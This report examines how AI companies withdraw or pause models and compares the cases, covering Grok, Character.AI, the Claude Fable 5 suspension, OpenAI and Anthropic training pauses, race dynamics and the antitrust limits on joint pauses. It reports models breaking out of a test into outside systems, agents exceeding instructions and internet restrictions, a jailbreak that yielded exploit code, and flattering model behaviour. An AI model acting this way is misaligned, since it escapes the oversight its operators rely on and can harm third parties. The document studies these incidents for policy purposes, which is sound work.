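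The limits did not fully work at first. The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that people could still use Grok to undress others in photographs, and TechSpot mentioned reports that the block was easy to bypass. On the evening of the announcement, journalists with a free account still got the separate Grok app to produce revealing images of a person. *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* called the result of the successive updates a "patchwork of limitations".

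Part of the trouble was that X changed the rules for only one way of reaching Grok and left others open. The local block was also weak because it depended on knowing where a user was and what the law there said. Even if a woman's country banned such images, someone elsewhere could still make one of her.

X could have switched off all editing of photographs of people until it had tested a fix. This would have inconvenienced users with harmless requests for a few weeks at most. Instead, X kept the tool running and restricted it twice, which left victims at risk while the company found out whether each limit worked. The tests of these limits date from the first days after the change and don't show how well the limits worked later.

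### Character.AI and users under 18

Character.AI let people create chatbots with invented personalities and talk to them for as long as they liked. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming sexual relationships with chatbots on the app. His family sued that October. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day of the lawsuit, the company introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors.

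Character.AI later added parental controls and stricter filters. More families sued over the following year, and on 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. Teenagers could at first talk to the chatbots for two hours a day. The company planned to reduce this limit in steps until the ban took full effect on 25 November, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. A gradual end makes sense because users may have grown attached to a character, and the sudden removal of GPT-4o that August had led to protests.

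The company said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators, safety experts and parents. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said people were asking how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concern explains why the remedy went much further than earlier ones. A filter can remove sexual or violent replies, but it can't do much about a teenager spending every evening with a chatbot, even if all its replies are allowed.

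Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, called the ban "the right thing to do" and said that a backlash from users would not change it, according to Mashable. The law firm Morrison Foerster suspected a more practical motive, because the change came after a lawsuit had blamed the app for a teenager's suicide. That first suit was a year old, so it can't explain the timing on its own. But the number of cases was growing, and the day before, two US senators had announced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions. The company may have wanted to act before a court or Congress forced it to. Its concern for teenagers could also have been sincere, since much the same evidence worried both its lawyers and parents.

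About a tenth of Character.AI's 20 million users were under 18, so the ban affected roughly 2 million people, though this estimate relies on the ages that users gave. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the ban while others questioned how the company would verify ages. OpenAI had the same difficulty with adult mode.

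Character.AI offered teenagers "Stories" in place of chat. In Stories, they choose between set paths through an adventure. The format kept the characters but removed the private, open-ended conversation that had caused the most concern. Feedbagel's *Character.AI launches structured Stories feature for teens, restricts open-ended chats* describes the format as open to adults too.

The ban was also a loss for teenagers who had used the app harmlessly. *How do teens use AI companions?*, published in Business Standard, analysed 2,236 posts by people aged 13 to 17 in the app's official online community. Of these users, 59% had created their own characters. One had written a three-book saga by chatting with them, and others used familiar characters for comfort before a maths test. Members of a fan community are probably more creative and enthusiastic than the average user, so the study is weak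 evidence of how many teenagers the app harmed. But it does show that an age limit, unlike a ban on particular accounts, affects everyone in the age group.

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, settled the Setzer case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI was bankrupt by late October. A ban on a tenth of its users may have contributed, as may legal costs or competition.

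Meta made a similar change in January 2026. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reported that the company would suspend its AI characters for teenagers worldwide until a revised version with more parental controls was ready. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant. The characters were one of many features for Meta, whereas Character.AI had to withdraw its main product from these users.

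### Claude Fable 5

The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, also covered Mythos 5, and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Under the categories in *Deployment corrections*, the order was a restriction on users.

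The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that it involved a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

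If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the suspension protected nobody from that technique. But Anthropic was defending its own product and wanted to restore sales, while the government has a different duty. An official who learns that someone got past a very capable model's safeguards within three days may reasonably worry about what the next person will find. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities.

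The suspension also affected companies that resold the model. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers that it did not know if or when the model would return. Customers could still use Anthropic's other, weaker models through the same service.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this kind of outside testing before a developer restores a model.

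On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day, so McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts the suspension as 19 days.

The models could return because the government lifted its order, but it is less clear what persuaded the government to do so. Along with the new classifier, Anthropic describes promises to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The government may have cared more about these promises than about the classifier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as "a fragile truce".

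Users got back a slightly worse product, because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic accepted this drawback to block a technique that it considered almost harmless, and presumably would not have done so without the order.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability. *Deployment corrections* had advised developers to settle such thresholds before an incident.

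### Why some companies act within days

The times in the table start from the first warning with a known date. For GPT-4o, the count starts when the release began, because OpenAI did not say when its testers raised their doubts.

| Case | Time from warning to action | Who applied pressure | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days to the first fix, 4 to the start of the reversal | Users, after some testers' doubts | The previous version |
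| Grok's image editing | About 7 days to the first limit, 12 to the second | The public, regulators and governments | The tool never closed; it kept running with limits |
| Character.AI chat for under-18s | About 12 months from the first lawsuit to the announcement, 13 to the ban | Families, lawmakers and regulators | "Stories" instead of open-ended chat |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same day as the government's order | US government, after Amazon's report | The same model with a stricter classifier |

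Public pressure seems to work fastest when anyone can see the harm and the company can remove its source without closing the product. Users could post GPT-4o's absurd praise online for others to mock, and OpenAI could restore the previous version. The harm at Character.AI happened in private conversations and often became public only through a lawsuit. It also came from open-ended chat, on which the company had built its business. Character.AI tried filters and parental controls for a year before it stopped offering open-ended chat to minors.

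The Grok case complicates this explanation. The images were public, the harm was obvious, and X could have disabled one feature, yet its first measure left the feature open to anyone who paid. A company also has to want to stop the harm more than it wants to keep the feature. In the Fable 5 case, there was no visible harm, but a legal order produced the fastest response of the four. Anthropic complied within hours even though it disagreed with the order.

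Four cases can't establish a rule, especially since somebody eventually acted in all of them. When a company ignores a warning and no scandal follows, outsiders don't hear about the warning. OpenAI revealed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o only because it had to explain the reversal. If users had complained less, the update might have stayed, and the testers would have looked wrong.

Companies can also deal with a problem quietly. A developer can change a hosted model and later reverse the change without announcing either, and a lawsuit that is settled confidentially may end before lawyers present internal documents in open court. Averages drawn from famous cases will therefore probably make companies look quicker to respond than they are. After a plane crash, a public body investigates and publishes its findings, even if the airline objects. No such body examined any of these four withdrawals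 before the product returned, and the fullest accounts of GPT-4o and Fable 5 come from the companies that made them.

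## Pausing training and the effect on later launches

During reinforcement learning, a model often runs programs and uses other software, so it may reach real systems while still in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the risks of developing and testing models inside a company grow as the models become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its staff's access to a new model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. A review just before launch comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, so a developer may have to stop one or the other.

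Pausing an early stage of training usually delays the launch. Each stage of development needs the result of the one before, so a delay in one pushes back the rest unless the company makes up the time. A pause in reinforcement learning delays the version in training, while a late start to pretraining delays every model the company plans to build on the new base model.

### OpenAI's pauses from July to October 2026

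In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face and four services OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. It held some work back for longer and paused again in September.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What continued | What ended the pause |
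|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Some research, under new controls | OpenAI had strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring |
| Work on Astra that fell short of a stricter security standard | From 7 August | Astra work that met the standard, and work on other models | Each task could restart once it met the standard |
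| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October | Work on less capable models and, apparently, the service to customers | OpenAI had fixed the fault and tested its systems again |

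OpenAI restarted its work in stages. In August, it dealt with research tasks one by one and gave priority to safety and alignment work. When the largest run restarted on 28 August, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Astra had no part in the July incident, but its possible Critical rating led to the restrictions of 7 August. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but weakened that promise in February.

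Accounts of the September pause differ on its cause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites that summer. In a report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI instead attributes the pause to the unauthorised internet access of 20 September. OpenAI's explanation is the better evidence of the cause, because the company described the faulty assumption in its safety case and what it had to fix before resuming. Embarrassment over the government websites may still have made executives more willing to stop training.

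The length of the pause also depends on which of the two dates counts as its start. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start on 20 September, the day of the incident. But OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first and decided later to stop the others. If it made that decision on 25 September, most of the work stopped for about six days.

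OpenAI will never resume training the model involved in the September incident. OpenAI's grading system had already correctly penalised the behaviour, so there was no faulty reward to correct before continuing.

Stopping that run took longer than it should have. Under a rule OpenAI set in August for its most serious alerts, staff were to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. This alert may have ranked below the most serious kind, but the delay shows that a company with a rule for pausing can still hesitate to pause.

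The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under the new requirements, so the August work had missed at least one important weakness. During the second pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, and it repaired previously unknown flaws before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

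### Where the computing power goes during a pause

When a company pauses training on one model, it can use the chips for others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

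These three figures are enough to estimate the effect on the total. If *A* is the computing power for Astra-class models before the change and *O* is the amount for all the others, then:

0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *O* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the total. The part of the fall that other models did not make up for was:

0.15 × 0.592 × *A* ÷ (*A* + 2.9 × *A*) ≈ 2%

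OpenAI restricted its most advanced model and still used about 98% as much computing power for this kind of training. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and OpenAI expects them to do so whenever new controls apply to only some models.

On 20 July, by contrast, OpenAI temporarily turned off a service that training runs across the company relied on, and the computing power it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. A company that wants to slow its overall progress therefore has to restrict more than one model. Restricting one model can still make sense if that model is the dangerous one, but the company's other models may improve in the meantime and make up part of the lost progress.

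### What Anthropic stopped and what it postponed

Anthropic paused some advanced training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, which affected models it had not yet released. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents, and that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of them.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 as a precaution. The company had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before starting, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

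Their work includes separate computing clusters with very restricted access, which should make it harder to steal the weights of the most sensitive models. Anthropic is also replacing some outside software with its own and improving its pretraining data. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though it isn't clear from that number how many were serious. Amodei said the number was typical for companies that use AI to search for flaws.

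Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Amodei may postpone the training run again if he is not satisfied with the progress on safety and security by January. This lets the company extend the delay, but also lets it decide for itself that it has made enough progress.

When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait applies only to that research, and staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as the company clears it for internal use. The wait is an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it later.

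The two-week wait probably delays Anthropic's progress by less than two weeks per model, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given them. They lose nothing if the company would have spent those two weeks on safety tests before letting staff use the model anyway. The exception for safety work will need careful judgement, because the same experiment can make a model both more obedient and more useful.

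AI already contributes enough to research to make such a wait worth testing. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to the Associated Press, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. If each model speeds up work on the next, a short wait at each step can add up.

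### Which of Anthropic's releases are on hold

Amodei announced another restriction in the same essay, and some reports confused it with the training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model, but they apply to the start of pretraining, so the delayed model doesn't exist yet. Separately, in a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He added that the company had pushed back some launches and had temporarily limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

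He didn't name any of the models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, and Scripps News reports that the company had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. So the pause on general releases can't have covered every new model throughout the autumn.

Anthropic may have begun the pause after 9 November. Fable 5.2 may also have been one of the delayed launches, released once its safeguards were ready. The most likely explanation is that the pause applies to models more capable than Fable 5.2, because Amodei wrote that the classifiers fell short of the standard that "more capable models require". In that case, Anthropic has finished, or nearly finished, at least one stronger model that it is keeping from the public.

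Customers can't tell from this which product will be late or by how much. The phrase "general release" also allows Anthropic to give a model to selected partners first, as it did with Mythos Preview. Better classifiers would end the pause, but Amodei gave no date and no score the classifiers must reach.

### How much of a six-week delay reaches the launch

If a company starts pretraining six weeks late and every later stage takes as long as planned, it launches the model six weeks late. Research during the delay can recover some of that time:

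delay to the launch = delay to the start − weeks recovered

The dates in the next table are made up for illustration. They assume that Anthropic had planned to start on 23 November 2026 and launch 26 weeks later, on 24 May 2027, but starts on 4 January 2027 instead.

| Weeks recovered | Delay to the launch | New launch date | Share of the delay that reaches the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks | 5 July 2027 | 100% |
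| 2 | 4 weeks | 21 June 2027 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 weeks | 7 June 2027 | 33% |

A company can recover time lost to a pause in several ways. Small experiments may settle questions about the model's design, so the main run needs fewer corrections. Staff can prepare the reinforcement learning tasks and safety tests in advance. More chips would also help. With 20% more computing power, a 15-week run could take 12.5 weeks if training speed rose in proportion. Anthropic expected to have all of its SpaceXAI capacity by December, so a run that starts in January may have more chips than one that started in November, but the company has not said where it will train the model.

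Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work, however, slows preparation of its next model, because some of them came from the pretraining and reinforcement-learning teams and would otherwise have helped with it. Safety tests also take time, and a company can't shorten them without making them weaker. If Amodei extends the delay in January, later launches will slip by the same number of extra weeks unless the company makes up that time too.

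The safety work could save time later. OpenAI took seven weeks to get from the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. If six weeks of preparation gave Anthropic a one-in-three chance of avoiding a similar setback, they would save it an average of:

7 × ⅓ ≈ 2.3 weeks

The one-in-three chance is invented, but the example shows why a delay before training may cost less than it seems. A company that finds a fault in a finished model has already paid for the training and may have told customers when to expect the model.

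It is hard to check these calculations against OpenAI's pauses. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, it had not given a clear release date for the model, so outsiders can't compare the actual launch on 3 September with a planned date. OpenAI said in November that its new requirements slow the pace of model releases, but it did not say by how much.

### Whether the pauses are long enough

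Amodei argues that Anthropic must slow down enough to handle the most dangerous stage of AI development safely, but thinks stopping altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

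Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If Anthropic had a three-month (13-week) lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks is 12% to 23% of it. But Anthropic's position depends on when it finishes the model. If it made up four of the six weeks, the delay would use up only about 15% of a three-month lead.

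In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, instead measures the delay by how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. The group's model gives a median of only two to three days, because research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Even so, six weeks can be a serious sacrifice for Anthropic and still give the world very little extra time.

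He rates the 14-day wait more highly. If Anthropic kept to it while AI took over more and more AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The longer estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty and depend on how strongly AI speeds up research. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

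The AI Futures Project wants a much longer halt. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align an AI far more capable than people. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group considers an international agreement necessary. It would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

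The disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is. If careful engineering can make AI safe, six weeks is enough to secure a computing cluster or repair a monitoring system, and a company can pause for another six when it needs to. If alignment requires scientific discoveries that may take years, a pause of a few weeks is mainly practice in stopping. Lifland sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice.

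thezvi supports several of the steps in Amodei's essay, such as independent audits of risk reports and the use of embedded evaluators, but calls the standard of safety that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". He objects that Amodei asserts that Anthropic can build AI safely without explaining why he thinks so, or how the company would discover that it was wrong in time to stop. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would separate Amodei's worry about China from his belief that AI should continue to advance in any case.

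President Trump sees no need to slow down. He told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and that people who favored doing so wanted to stop the country's progress because it was far ahead of China. He also thinks fears about AI are overblown, although he had just agreed with China's president to share information about the technology's dangers. He was talking about national policy, not whether OpenAI should have kept training models on systems it knew were faulty. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days at most, and the company used it to repair flaws that its own agents could have exploited.

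## Competition and the cost of delaying alone

A company that delays a launch on its own bears all the losses from waiting, while its rivals can still launch and take its customers. So even a company that would like the whole industry to slow down may decide to hurry.

### A two-company example

Suppose two companies have each finished a model. Each must choose between launching now and spending three more months on safety tests, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each company gains, in made-up units.

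| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A gains 1, B gains 4 |
| **A launches now** | A gains 4, B gains 1 | A gains 2, B gains 2 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to launch a product or wait. If B waits, A gains 4 by launching and 3 by waiting. If B launches, A gains 2 by launching and only 1 by waiting. Launching is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both launch and gain 2 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

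Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that launches early. Launching early then brings 2 if the rival waits and 0 if the rival also launches early. Waiting still brings 3 and 1, so it is now better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, because launching early was worth only 1 more than waiting. The penalty also has to be likely. If a company expects to escape it half the time, a penalty of 2 averages only 1, which just cancels the gain from launching early.

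AI companies face this choice repeatedly, which the example leaves out. If one hasty launch ends the cooperation for good, the company that hurried gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always above 50%. Cooperation also requires each company to notice when the other skips its tests, and it fails if a single launch is valuable enough to end the contest.

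Real companies don't know the numbers in the table either. A company that believes its model is harmless sees little point in waiting, and it may be right. Cooperation is harder with more than two companies, because one that launches early can take customers from all the others. The table also counts only the companies' gains. A rushed launch may hurt people who use neither product, which would make hurrying worse than the table shows. But customers lose out when two useful products arrive late, which is one reason agreements between rivals to wait are legally suspect.

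### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ* |
| *μ* | How much capability matters compared with cutting safety |
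| *s* | The level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
| *e* | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

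In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. But the cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

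*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams take every precaution.

When every team knows every capability, the result depends on the gap between the best team and the second best. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

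There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability and the weaker ones take more risks. For *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

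More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

Surprisingly, the race in this model is never safer when teams know their own strength, or everyone's, than when they know nothing. A team that knows nothing has no reason to gamble more than the others. A team that learns it is behind has little to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's strength or only their own can vary, but knowing everyone's is safer when capability matters little and enmity is below 1.

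Leading AI companies publish test scores and launch within weeks of one another, so they are closest to the last column. Outsiders could still inspect their safety work, because the dangerous information in the model is about who is ahead, and an inspector could instead report whether a rival has kept its promise to wait. The model also has one winner and one prize, whereas real companies share a market and can repair many faults after launch, so it is a better guide to what makes a race more dangerous than to the actual odds.

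### Reports of shortened tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

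Sources told the Financial Times in April 2025 that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, while some testers of GPT-4 had had six months. The sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

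Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they agree with each other, and OpenAI replied by defending the quality of its tests without claiming that testing took as long as before. Automation saves time, but an automated test finds only what its designer thought to look for, and it might miss the kind of fault that took human testers two months to find.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its safeguards, but cleared the model within four weeks, when Anthropic's leading model was already on sale.

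### Delays because a model is too weak

Competition can also delay a launch, because releasing a flagship model weaker than its rivals' shows that a company has fallen behind. Meta announced Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 while still training it. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had delayed the model because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta later turned to a new family of models called Muse.

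Google had a similar problem with Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it previewed in May 2026 and promised for June. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the model was weak at programming. Google added more programming examples to its training data in late June, but this helped less than it had hoped. It then reportedly restarted training. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 16 July, and Google eventually shelved the model.

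Delays like these don't necessarily make a model safer. Google's engineers reportedly used the extra time to improve the model's programming, and a more capable model may need more safety testing than the original.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different reason for a delay to Muse. In a post of 15 September 2026, quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he said that Meta had held the model back "for several months to focus on safety and security". The statement is on the record, but he gave no original launch date and named no test that Muse had failed. He was also using the delay to argue that a company can wait without asking its rivals to do the same, so he had a reason to present it as a safety decision. Safety could be a true but incomplete explanation if the model was also weak.

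Zuckerberg's larger argument is that the numbers in the two-company example are wrong. He thinks customers won't use agents that ignore their wishes, and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm, so careful companies will win anyway. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also expects market pressure to hold developers accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Both men are probably right about faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files. Customers have much less reason to punish a company whose model serves them well but helps someone attack a stranger.

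### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In June, Anthropic wrote in an essay that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

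Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's less protected model, but it must first confirm that the real-world danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument for such clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may achieve nothing. Anthropic argued in June that if one developer paused, another would take the lead, and that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. OpenAI could add that strict safeguards on its own model protect few people once anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This view has some historical support. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on all developers to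 pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

The main objection is that these promises are weakest when the race is closest, which is when the danger is highest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A company with a comfortable lead can easily wait anyway. Several companies with clauses like OpenAI's could also lower their standards in turn, each citing the one before. OpenAI's conditions partly guard against this, since a public announcement would let outsiders dispute its reasoning, but OpenAI still decides for itself how dangerous its rival's model is.

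A company that promises to wait if a competitor waits at least invites that competitor to cooperate, which makes this a better promise than saying it may hurry if the competitor hurries. But a company can keep either promise while everyone launches. For both companies to delay, they need some way to start together and check on each other.

### Pausing together under antitrust law

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a scheme called coordinated pausing. As Felstead describes it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger, find ways to reduce it, and resume work once their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

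The scheme could violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and selling products. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI and competition, thinks the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause.

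| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since the companies have agreed on nothing |
| A shared auditor | Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, since one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| A formal agreement | The companies promise one another to pause | High, since a court may condemn it without weighing the benefits |
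| A legal duty | A statute requires developers to stop at set thresholds | Low, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, notices to rivals, checks, and consequences for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement. The companies might not be able to defend that agreement on safety grounds. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

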